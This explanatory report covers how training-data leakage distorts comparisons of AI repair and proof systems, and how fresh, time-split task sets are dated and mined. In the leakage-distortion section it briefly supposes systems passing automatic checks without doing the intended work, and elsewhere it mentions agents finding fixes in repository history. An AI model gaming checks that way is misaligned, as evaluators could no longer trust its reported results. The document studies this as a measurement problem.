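# Fresh and time-split task sets for comparing program repair and theorem proving systems

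## Repair tasks, proof tasks and what training leakage does to a comparison

Researchers usually compare AI systems at programming or mathematics by giving them the same tasks and counting how many each one gets right. Repair tasks and proof tasks suit this well because a computer can mark the answers. In a repair task, the system must fix a bug in real software, and a suite of tests checks whether the fix works. In a proof task, it must prove a theorem in a formal language, and a proof checker tests whether the proof is valid. A system's pass rate is the share of tasks on which its output passes the automatic check.

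Most of these tasks come from public material, such as open-source code and old mathematics competitions, and developers train language models on the same material. A system's training data may therefore include a task and its solution, and this is more likely for a system trained later. The usual remedies are to use only tasks that appeared after the training data of every compared system ended, or to keep a fixed set of tasks out of training.

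### Repair tasks

The common format for repair tasks comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and touched the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without each fix and dropped every candidate for which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

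A task has four parts. The issue text is a user's bug report or feature request, 195 words long on average. The repository snapshot is the project's code before the fix, with about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines on average. The reference patch is the human-written fix, which typically changes only 33 lines in one or two files. The fourth part is the hidden tests, which the system never sees.

In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the issue is that Django accepts usernames ending in a line break. Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final line break. The reference patch replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. A system under test receives the issue report and the code, and has to find the right file among thousands and submit its own edit.

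Two kinds of hidden tests then check the edit. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username with a trailing line break and check that the code rejects it. Regression tests pass both before and after the fix, and they detect edits that break something else. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 regression tests. The edit counts as a solution only if every test passes. It need not resemble the reference patch, although the project's developers knew that patch when they wrote the tests.

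Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests checked for things it never mentioned. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded any task that even one reviewer had a serious complaint about, which removed about two thirds of them. From the rest it assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that became the usual benchmark for coding systems. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set; by early 2026 the best pass rate on the Verified set was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories.

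### Proof tasks

A proof task gives the system a formal statement, and the system has to supply a proof that a machine will accept. Most current work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. In the line `example : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl`, the part before `:=` is the statement and the part after it is the proof. `rfl` is a tactic, a small program that builds a piece of proof, and it succeeds because both sides compute to the same number. Real proofs combine many tactics and use earlier theorems.

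Those earlier theorems mostly come from Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean's users maintain. Rothgang (2026) reports in *Introduction to Mathlib* that it has 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. Someone proving a new theorem imports what they need from Mathlib and writes the statement and the proof, which Lean then checks.

Lean accepts a finished proof only if its kernel, a small program, verifies each step against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, explains why its small size matters. A tactic or an AI system can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to what a user has to trust, because it must produce a proof in the kernel's own language. The Lean developers' manual notes that independent implementations of the kernel exist. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, several of these accept all of Mathlib,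 the fastest in about a minute.

A proof task needs no hidden tests because the proof assistant's kernel checks the entire proof, whereas a test suite only samples a program's behaviour and can miss a mistake. The kernel cannot check statement fidelity, which is whether the formal theorem means the same thing as the informal problem.

The familiar sets of proof tasks are old and public. *miniF2F* has 488 statements from mathematics contests, ranging from school level to the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes *PutnamBench* as having 672 problems used between 1962 and 2023 in the Putnam competition for American undergraduates.

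### Cutoffs, contamination and three kinds of leakage

A system's training cutoff is the date when its training data is said to end. Contamination is the presence of a task, its solution or a close copy in that data. A time split divides tasks by date so that each system is scored on tasks created after its own cutoff. A fresh task is a recently collected one that is later than the cutoff of every system compared. A held-out set is a fixed collection of tasks that its makers keep out of training by secrecy, licence or agreement rather than by date.

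Time splits have been part of this task format from the start. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that their collection process could keep supplying issues newer than any model's training data. They also compared pass rates on tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, for instance, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the right files. This reassured them at the time, but a difference is hard to detect when a model solves only about one task in twenty.

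"Leakage" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

Solution leakage is contamination in the strict sense, where the training data included the reference patch or a formal proof of the statement. This can happen without anyone copying a benchmark. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that people who assemble code for training tend to collect the latest version of each repository, which already contains the old fixes. Across the six common sets of repair tasks they examined, over 85% of the source repositories appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and more than half of the reference patches are still present in their repositories.

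Repository leakage is milder. The model trained on the project, or on Mathlib, and learned its file names and conventions, though not necessarily the answer to the task. This is hard to call cheating, since a programmer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage, and a prover with no exposure to Mathlib would be of little use. It becomes a problem when a reader uses the pass rate to predict performance on private code the model has never seen, or when only one of two compared systems has the advantage.

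Run-time leakage occurs when a system can find the solution while it works, for example in the repository's stored history. It does not depend on training, so even a perfect time split cannot prevent it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points on SWE-bench Pro, a newer repair set, once access to that history was blocked.

Leakage is harder to trace for theorem provers. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) observes that the developers of most AI provers do not fully disclose their training data, and that *PutnamBench* users are asked not to publish the formal proofs they generate. This request helps keep formal proofs out of training data, but models can still train on decades of Putnam solutions already published in ordinary mathematical prose.

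### How leakage distorts a comparison

Suppose two equally skilled systems each solve 40% of tasks that were not in their training data. None of the test tasks were in the older system's training data, so its pass rate is 40%. The newer system's training data included 30% of the test tasks, and it solves 90% of those, so its pass rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The 15-point gain between generations comes entirely from leakage.

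In general, let *s* be the pass rate on unseen tasks, *c* the share of the set that the system has seen, and *m* its pass rate on the seen part. The measured score is

*s* + *c*(*m* − *s*),

so the inflation is *c*(*m* − *s*). If two systems had the same inflation, it would cancel out of the difference between them. Between generations there is no reason to expect that, since *c* tends to grow as cutoffs move later.

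Contamination also inflates scores less as skill grows. A system that solves 80% of unseen tasks, with the same 30% exposure and the same 90% success rate on seen tasks, scores 83%, a gain of 3 points compared with 15 for the weaker system. The same amount of contamination can therefore badly distort a comparison of weak systems and barely affect a comparison of strong ones.

Leakage can also distort a comparison of how often systems pass the check without doing the intended work. Suppose an older and a newer system both do this on 10% of unseen tasks, but the newer one saw 30% of the test tasks in training. It reproduces the real fix on those tasks, so its measured rate is 7%, compared with 10% for the older system. The newer system appears to be an improvement, even though the two would have the same rate on new tasks.

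### Evidence from probing models for memorised tasks

The most direct evidence is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract memorized details of the benchmark from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It then had 15 turns with the target model, in which it could change the instructions, rephrase the question or write the opening words of the target's reply. After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new detail about the task the target had revealed and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answer and might have given it away, a second judge checked each strong case for hints. OpenAI's staff then read the strong cases they published.

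One of those is the Django username task. Given no detail of the task beyond its identifier, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug and gave both old patterns, both corrected ones, and the line numbers of the change, though it got the title slightly wrong. A good programmer could work out the switch from `$` to `\Z` by reading the issue, but nobody could work out the line numbers from the identifier.

All three models reproduced a reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The probes show that the models had been exposed to parts of the benchmark, but not how much of it, because OpenAI does not report the number of strong cases.

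OpenAI had first become suspicious because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible, some of them because the tests required something the issue did not mention. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the parameter and a correct guess that it was added around version 4.1. OpenAI traces this to the release notes. This is repository leakage, since the model need not have seen the patch, and it was enough to pass the task. A system whose training data ended before that release would have had to guess the parameter's name.

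### The file-finding experiments

Another approach is to give a model too little information to do a task and see whether it succeeds anyway. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which files a fix would have to change. The models got either the issue text alone or the issue text and a list of the repository's file paths, but never any code. The issues came from all 500 Verified tasks, from 500 issues in five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and from two monthly batches of SWE-rebench, a repair set whose makers keep adding new tasks. The table gives the percentage of issues on which each model named every edited file, or at least one.

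| Source of issues (Claude 3.5 / Claude 3.7) | Issue only: every file | Issue only: at least one | Issue and paths: every file | Issue and paths: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65 / 63.2 | 72.8 / 71 | 76 / 73 | 83.6 / 82.4 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 / 12 | 43 / 44.6 | 21 / 17.6 | 68.6 / 59.8 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 / 19.3 | 34.9 / 38.5 | 43.1 / 44.0 | 87.2 / 81.7 |
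| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12 / 8 | 34 / 30 | 28 / 22 | 74 / 70 |

The models named every edited file from the issue alone for nearly two thirds of the Verified tasks, but for fewer than one in five tasks in any other set. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen the Verified tasks themselves. They argue that general familiarity with open-source projects should have helped just as much with other popular projects.

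The last column of the table makes that conclusion less secure. When given the file paths, the models found at least one correct file about as often in the January 2025 batch as in the Verified set. Their disadvantage on the newer issues therefore came largely from not having the list of paths. They seem to have learned much of that list in training for the twelve SWE-bench repositories, which points to repository leakage. A gap remains in naming every correct file, but patches that touch more files would also widen it, and the study does not adjust for that.

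Separating the two explanations requires new issues from the same old repositories. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, collected 217 of them. On a similar file-finding test, accuracy reached 76% on Verified tasks, and all ten models did worse on the newer issues. In a more telling experiment, the researchers deleted from a file the functions that the reference patch changes, then asked the model to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that exactly matched the human code. For Claude 4 Opus, this share was 34.9% on Verified tasks and 18.2% on the newer issues, the latter being about the same as on unrelated projects. Familiarity with a repository should help equally with its old and new issues, so most of the difference looks like memory of particular solutions.

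They also gave eight models only the lines of code that come before each fix. Each model reproduced at least one changed passage word for word on between 11.7% and 31.6% of the Verified tasks. Within the Claude family, the figure rose from 12.1% for 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for 4 Opus. Some of the changed passages are probably short enough to guess, and stronger models guess better, so memory does not explain the whole rise. But a rise in recall would still spoil a comparison between generations. Nearly all the tasks predate the cutoffs of all these models, so choosing tasks that every model could have seen in training does not ensure that the models recall them equally.

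### How much of the score is memory

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the advantage models get from remembering a repository. Their software disguises the repository while keeping its behaviour the same. It rewords the issue, renames files and functions consistently (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorders definitions and rewrites some of the code near the bug. The repair system edits the disguised repository, and the software translates the edits back so that the usual tests can be run. Pass rates on Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth lost 14.4 points, on 300 tasks picked because the models showed the strongest signs of remembering them. Renaming caused most of the drop.

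To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without. This is the right control, but a small one. A loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

Wu and colleagues removed the tasks a model had probably seen and scored it on the rest. They first tested whether the repository was in the training data by checking if the model could complete odd, repeated snippets that occur almost nowhere else. Then they checked whether the reference patch, or code that does the same thing, was still in the repository at the model's cutoff. For most of the ten best systems on the Verified leaderboard, this left 174 of the 500 tasks, and their pass rates dropped by 5% to 12% of their original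 value. Part of that drop comes from a change in the mix of tasks, since those that take a programmer one to four hours make up 14% of the remaining tasks, compared with 8% of the full set. On those longer tasks alone, every system's pass rate fell by more than 20% of its original value, but at most 25 such tasks remained, so a single task changes the figure by four points or more.

For the best system built on each model, the relative drop fell from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. Wu and colleagues read this as newer models generalising better. The formula above also predicts a smaller drop as skill on unseen tasks approaches the pass rate on seen ones, because memory has less to add. The drop can therefore shrink even if contamination does not. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that leakage of general question sets into training got sharply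 worse in the autumn of 2026.

These figures reverse the expected bias in a comparison between generations. If memory accounted for two fifths of a 2023 system's score and a twentieth of a 2025 system's, the older score is proportionally more inflated, and the Verified set understates how many times better the newer system is.

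## Deciding which tasks count as unseen by which system

A time split needs a date for every task and a cutoff for every system. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of how to test and operate coding systems, writes the eligibility rule as an inequality. A task *t* is eligible for a model *m* only if

first public date of *t* > training cutoff of *m*.

If a model's cutoff is June 2025, an issue first published that August counts as unseen and one from May does not, even if a benchmark's makers add both in September. A task set is therefore "post-cutoff" only relative to a particular model. In practice, both the model's cutoff and the task's first publication date are uncertain.

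### Choosing the date of a task

Suppose a user describes a bug in a project's public chat in January 2026 and opens an issue about it in February. A developer proposes a fix in April, and the project merges it in July. If a model's training data ends on 31 May, the task counts as fresh by its merge date, even though the complete fix had been public for at least a month before the cutoff. Using the proposal date would correctly exclude the task, but it can still admit other tasks whose issues were public before the cutoff. Using the issue date can admit tasks whose bugs had already been described in chat.

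| Date used | What it lets through | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Repository created | Old code that someone copied or moved into a new repository | Nearly every task from an established project |
| Issue opened | Bugs that people had already discussed elsewhere or fixed in a related project | Old issues with recent fixes |
| Fix proposed | Issue text and discussion from before the cutoff | Fixes that were public before the cutoff but merged after it |
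| Fix merged | Complete fixes that waited in public for approval | Only fixes merged before the cutoff |
| Formal proof published | Theorems with old proofs in ordinary mathematical prose | Theorems with an older formal proof |

Builders should at least require the proposed fix to be dated after the cutoff, since the answer usually becomes public with the fix. Requiring the issue to be later than the cutoff as well rules out older discussions in which someone may have pointed to the faulty line. Requiring the repository itself to be created after the cutoff would also prevent most repository leakage, but it would exclude all mature projects.

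A reasonable rule is to date each task by the earliest public date among its issue, fix and tests. Some exposure will still come before that date. Jarmak mentions issues that appeared in a public chat before they reached the tracker, security fixes that developers coordinated in private, and commits that appear on several hosting sites. Jarmak advises picking one event and keeping enough of each task's history to revisit the choice.

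Published datasets can be vague about which date must fall after a model's training cutoff. *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2023) presents 76 Java bugs from after September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI then gave for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper variously describes the bugs as fixed after that date, as coming from pull requests created after it, and as commits merged after it, but the collection procedure uses the pull request's creation date. This is the strictest of the three criteria, so the bugs should meet all of them, though the bug reports themselves may be older than the cutoff.

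Proof tasks need at least two dates, because a theorem's first proof and its first formal proof can be decades apart. If someone writes the first Lean proof of a 1985 Putnam problem this month, the formal proof is new, but the solution has been in print for decades. Such a task tests whether a system can turn known mathematics into Lean. To test whether it can find proofs, the builder has to date the task by the first published solution in any form.

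### Establishing a system's cutoff

Developers usually state cutoffs only to the month. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, which could mean 1 June or 30 June. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an exact date of 30 April 2026.

Two documents from the same developer can also give different dates. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's training data ended in May 2026 and that the model was released on 24 July. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model, which the European Union requires, reports that the company collected some of the data as late as July. The documents could both be correct if the pages collected in July were old, or if the late data was of another kind, such as prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Since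 an outsider cannot tell, July is the safer cutoff.

These summaries do not cover every model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists models that the lab believes must have a summary but for which it could not find one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The lab also complains that OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 gives no exact date for the latest data and does not indicate whether training continues on newer material.

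A single cutoff date can also hide differences in how recent the training data is across domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the warning for the newer model. Only the later date is safe for deciding whether a task is unseen, because one recent source is enough to leak it.

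Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, had earlier studied the same problem in models whose training data outsiders could inspect. They took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's text each model predicted best. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the text of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new editions contain much old material. The software for removing duplicates had missed many copies with small differences.

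Pages written before a task existed cannot leak it, so old pages in a new crawl do not contaminate a fresh task set. However, a model trained on such a crawl may have seen little material from the year or two before its cutoff, so tasks from that period cannot be reliably counted as "seen". This weakens any test for a jump in scores at the cutoff.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's training cutoff by testing what it knows. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Twelve of the models had no published cutoff. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B was July 2024, but the model's answers got worse after September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed one drop in February 2023 and a second in December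 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have been trained mainly on data up to the first drop and then given a more limited update.

An estimate of this kind can show that a stated cutoff is too early, but it should never be used to move a cutoff earlier, because a model that knows little of the news from 2024 may still have trained on code from 2024. The result for GPT-3.5 is more worrying. Lee and colleagues relied on its stated cutoff of September 2021, but in a later version Pęzik and colleagues found a drop in September 2021 and another in April 2022. This suggests that the later version knew something about the seven months in between, so it would not be safe to treat bugs from those months as fresh for it.

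Where no cutoff is available, researchers often use the model's release date instead. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date is a firm upper limit on the cutoff only for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and is less reliable for models available only through a developer's online service. Using the release date also excludes eligible tasks. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a stated cutoff of January, so using its release date would exclude more than four months of eligible material.

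### Adding a safety margin

The builder of the task set starts from the latest training cutoff given in any of the developer's documents. If a document gives only a month, the builder uses the last day of that month. If the documents give no cutoff, the builder can use the system's release date instead. The builder then adds a margin to this date and counts only later tasks as unseen by that system.

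There is no agreed size for the margin. The two documents for Claude Opus 5 are up to two months apart, so two months seems a defensible margin when only one document is available. It would also exclude some tasks whose fixes circulated shortly before anyone formally proposed them. It would not have covered the seven months in the GPT-3.5 case, but a longer margin would remove more tasks from a collection that is usually already small.

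### One common window or one window per system

Once the cutoffs are settled, evaluators can choose the tasks in two ways. With a common window, every system attempts the same tasks, all dated after the latest cutoff among the systems. With separate windows, each system attempts every task dated after its own cutoff, which gives systems with earlier cutoffs more tasks.

An example comparison covers three systems and uses tasks collected up to the end of October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as that model's training cutoff, and *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June for its model. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April. The monthly counts of usable tasks in this example are invented.

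| Month of 2026 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable tasks | 60 | 65 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 50 |

| System | Stated cutoff | Tasks after the cutoff | Tasks after a two-month margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 480 | 355 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 300 | 190 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 190 | 105 |
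| All three (common window) | June 2026 | 190 | 105 |

With the margin, the common window contains only the 105 tasks from September and October, 22% of the collection. With that many tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Separate windows would give Claude Fable 5 more than three times as many tasks.

With separate windows, however, the systems would attempt different tasks. Suppose all three are equally skilled and solve 60% of the tasks from April to August, but only 50% of those from September and October, which are harder. Claude Fable 5 would then score 57%, GPT-6 Astra 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 50%. Systems would seem to be getting worse with each generation, although the whole difference comes from the mix of months. In a common window of September and October, all three would score 50%. A common window gives every system the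 same tasks, though it does not make those tasks representative or equal in difficulty to last year's.

Separate windows are still useful for measuring how one system performs on as many unseen tasks as possible, but the resulting pass rates should not be ranked against each other. Jarmak warns against merging neighbouring windows until the margin of error looks acceptable. A merged window can start before a model's cutoff and include tasks that the dates were meant to exclude.

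Choosing systems with similar cutoffs can avoid much of the loss of tasks. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Based on that date, someone comparing those three could use every task from February 2026 onwards, except those within the margin, without favouring any of them.

### What a correct date still misses

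A task can come from a new pull request, with its own issue, tests and date, and still resemble something in the training data. Developers copy old code into new repositories, along with its bugs. A project may fix a bug in its current version and apply the same fix to an older release months later. A library rewritten in another language may have a bug that the original's developers fixed years ago. In the last two cases, a model that trained on the earlier fix has in effect seen the answer to the later task.

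Filtering training data by source does not ensure that a task is unseen. The makers of FalconRW, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues examined, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but its training data still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied. Code is copied between sites in much the same way.

A builder can search public training data directly for near-copies. Lee and colleagues did this with StarCoder, an open model for code, counting a test or method as exposed if at least 90% of it matched the training data. By that standard, 59% of the bugs in Defects4J, an older Java collection, had probably leaked, but none of the oldest tests in their own collection had. One of those tests overlapped by 66%, which they attributed to the age of the projects. A threshold like this can miss a leaked fix, because a short fix may appear in full in the training data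 even if the rest of a long method has changed. This is a reason to search for the fix itself, as Wu and colleagues did.

Jarmak notes that a model developer may have had private access to material before it became public. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports training on private third-party datasets and on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. A programmer who works out a fix with a coding assistant may therefore have shared it with the assistant's developer before opening the pull request. There is no evidence of how often such sessions contain tasks that later appear in benchmarks, and the dates when tasks became public cannot show this.

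Finally, the system may change after the builder has recorded its cutoff. The developer can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller amount of data) and may not state a new cutoff. Under the European rules, a provider must update its summary after further training that changes the content, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the interval at six months unless a significant change requires an earlier update. An evaluator could therefore rely on a summary that is several months out of date.

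A model's name can also start to refer to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. An evaluator who started a run on 3.7 Flash in September and finished it in late October would have mixed results from two models under one name. Both models have the same stated cutoff, so every task would still look eligible. Names ending in "latest" are even riskier. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

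Many developers offer snapshots, which are fixed, named versions of a model. OpenAI lists a single snapshot for GPT-6 Astra, and its name, `gpt-6-astra`, contains no date. An evaluator using such a model should record the date of every run, check the developer's change log, and run all the systems within a short period.

### Can a gap in scores reveal exposure?

Because dates miss so much, a warning based on scores would be useful. One of Jarmak's evaluation tools splits results into tasks from before and after the model's cutoff and displays a warning if the pass rates differ by more than five percentage points. Jarmak says there is no evidence that this threshold detects exposure. The warning has appeared only on replayed test data, never in a live evaluation.

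The tool dates each task by the creation of its repository, so a bug reported last week in a ten-year-old project counts as old. A gap between scores on older and newer tasks could then reflect a difference between mature and new projects. Chance alone can also produce a gap. If a system solves half of all tasks regardless of age and is tested on 100 older and 100 newer ones, its score on the older tasks will be more than five points higher over a fifth of the time.

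The threshold can also miss real exposure. In the earlier example, contamination raised a strong system's pass rate by only three points. The split is still worth storing, because anyone who later learns a more accurate date for a task or a cutoff can recompute the results.

### Why every window expires

Once a window's tasks are public, the next generation of systems can train on them. The tasks remain unseen by older systems that have not changed, but they no longer suit a comparison that includes a newer one. Claude Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Claude Fable 5, and its stated cutoff is five months later than Claude Fable 5's. In the worked example, adding Claude Fable 5.1 to a comparison of the other two systems cuts the common window from 190 tasks to 105. Adding a fourth system with a cutoff at the end of August, using the same margin, would leave none of the 480 tasks.

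Running the comparison can make tasks lose their unseen status sooner. Each request sends the issue text and code to the developer's servers, and the developer may be allowed to keep them for training. An evaluator who wants to reuse the tasks should refuse that permission where the service offers a choice, and keep the solutions private.

Evaluators can keep collecting new tasks, but older systems may no longer be available to attempt them. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash through its programming interface on 13 August 2026 and redirected requests for it eight weeks later. After that, nobody could use the interface to test the model for the first time or to rerun it on tasks from November. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, which leaves time to run it alongside its successors on tasks from several later windows. An evaluator who keeps a copy of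 an open-weight model can run it on tasks from any future window.

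## Mining fresh repair tasks from public repositories

GitHub Recent Bugs, a set of 76 Java bugs that Lee and colleagues published in 2023, was an early collection built around a training cutoff. They gathered the bugs only once, so the set went out of date as models with later cutoffs appeared. Subsequent builders therefore automated the collection process so that they could keep adding tasks.

The cloud-computing company Nebius runs one of these automated projects, SWE-rebench, and researchers at Microsoft run another, SWE-bench-Live. Both keep the SWE-bench format but use language models for much of the work that people did for the original. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) also lists SWE-MERA, a smaller set of 300 Python tasks from 200 repositories.

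### Finding fixes that come with an issue and tests

One SWE-rebench task comes from scikit-rf, a Python library for radio engineering. A user noticed that two lines of a plotting function checked the variable `x` instead of `y`, and posted the corrected lines in an issue. To turn a report like this into a task, the builder needs a merged pull request that mentions the issue and changes both the code and the tests. A program then splits the pull request into the changes to test files, which become the hidden tests, and everything else, which becomes the reference patch.

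*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 Python repositories. It kept those that the developers had merged, that resolved a single issue, and that changed some tests and no more than 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained, of which 21,336 became tasks.

The second version of the pipeline covers 20 programming languages. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, report what was left after each stage:

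| Stage | Pull requests | Share of previous stage | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Also has a linked issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Comes from a sufficiently active repository | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| Project builds, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Language models find the issue clear | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
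| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Many of the others dropped out for reasons unrelated to the bug, since most developers do not add a test or name an issue when they fix something.

For some pull requests without an issue, the V2 team had a language model write a problem statement from the developer's description and the patch. This added over 120,000 tasks, but statements written from the patch can reveal the solution. Of 509 statements checked, 23% contained some detail of the solution and 2.4% revealed it explicitly. Such leaks may be tolerable in training data, but they would distort a comparison of repair systems.

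Changes unrelated to the fix can also end up in a mined task. The original SWE-bench compared the code before the pull request with the code after the merge, and other developers may have merged unrelated work in between. The hidden tests could then check for features not described in the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues avoid this by using the last commit on the pull request's own branch, if the branch still exists.

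### Rebuilding the project

The tests cannot run until someone has installed the project as it was before the fix, with compatible versions of every library it uses. This used to be the slowest part of the work. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took over 200 hours for SWE-Gym, an earlier set. Another set, Multi-SWE-bench, took 68 annotators about a year to produce 1,632 tasks.

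In the first version of SWE-rebench, a language model read a project's installation files and wrote a recipe specifying the Python version, the packages to install and how to run the tests. If the recipe failed, the model read the error messages and corrected it. In 31% of repositories, the method worked for at least one task.

For V2, Badertdinov and colleagues switched to an agent that works inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system. The agent installs packages, runs the tests and tries again when something breaks. On 103 repositories for which they already had a working installation, the best configuration succeeded on 27.1% in one attempt and 62.7% within ten. To save computing, the main pipeline allowed one attempt per repository, and it succeeded on only about a fifth of them. Many of the missing projects could therefore have been installed with more attempts.

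Installation also gets harder as a task ages. If a project does not specify exact library versions, the installer fetches the newest ones, which may no longer work with the old code. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by hiding every package version released after the task's snapshot. SWE-rebench records the exact versions after the first successful installation and reuses them.

Microsoft's installation agent, RepoLaunch, now handles several languages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *RepoLaunch* to make repair tasks in C/C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript and Rust. Of 8,100 sampled issues, a language model judged 3,320 to be usable. RepoLaunch built the project for 2,698 of those and produced working test commands for 2,418, of which 1,077 became tasks. Li and colleagues put model fees at about $1.70 per attempted installation, or roughly $5 per finished task. They also point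 out that SWE-MERA installs projects by fixed rules, which cannot react to errors as RepoLaunch does and so cover fewer projects.

### Running the tests before and after the fix

As in the original SWE-bench, a candidate is kept only if the reference patch makes at least one failing test pass. In Li and colleagues' sample, fewer than half of the projects that reached this step met the condition. When they ran the same procedure on tasks from older, hand-checked sets, 91.5% met it. They conclude that most of the rejected pull requests had no test that failed without the fix.

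A test can also pass or fail at random, for example because it depends on timing. V2 ran each project's full test suite three times and dropped 970 tasks whose results changed. Three runs will not catch every unstable test, since one that fails once in ten runs still has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row. The risk of rejecting a correct patch grows with the number of tests, because a single failure is enough to reject it. SWE-bench-Live tasks have a median of 1,865 regression tests, compared with 51 in the original SWE-bench.

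### Machine-made quality labels

A task can pass all these checks and still be unfair. One SWE-rebench task is based on an issue that gives little explanation beyond "the new syntax doesn't work" and a complaint that the program handles arguments wrongly. OpenAI paid people to check for such problems when it made SWE-bench Verified. Human review is impractical for tens of thousands of tasks, so language models judge the tasks in mined sets instead.

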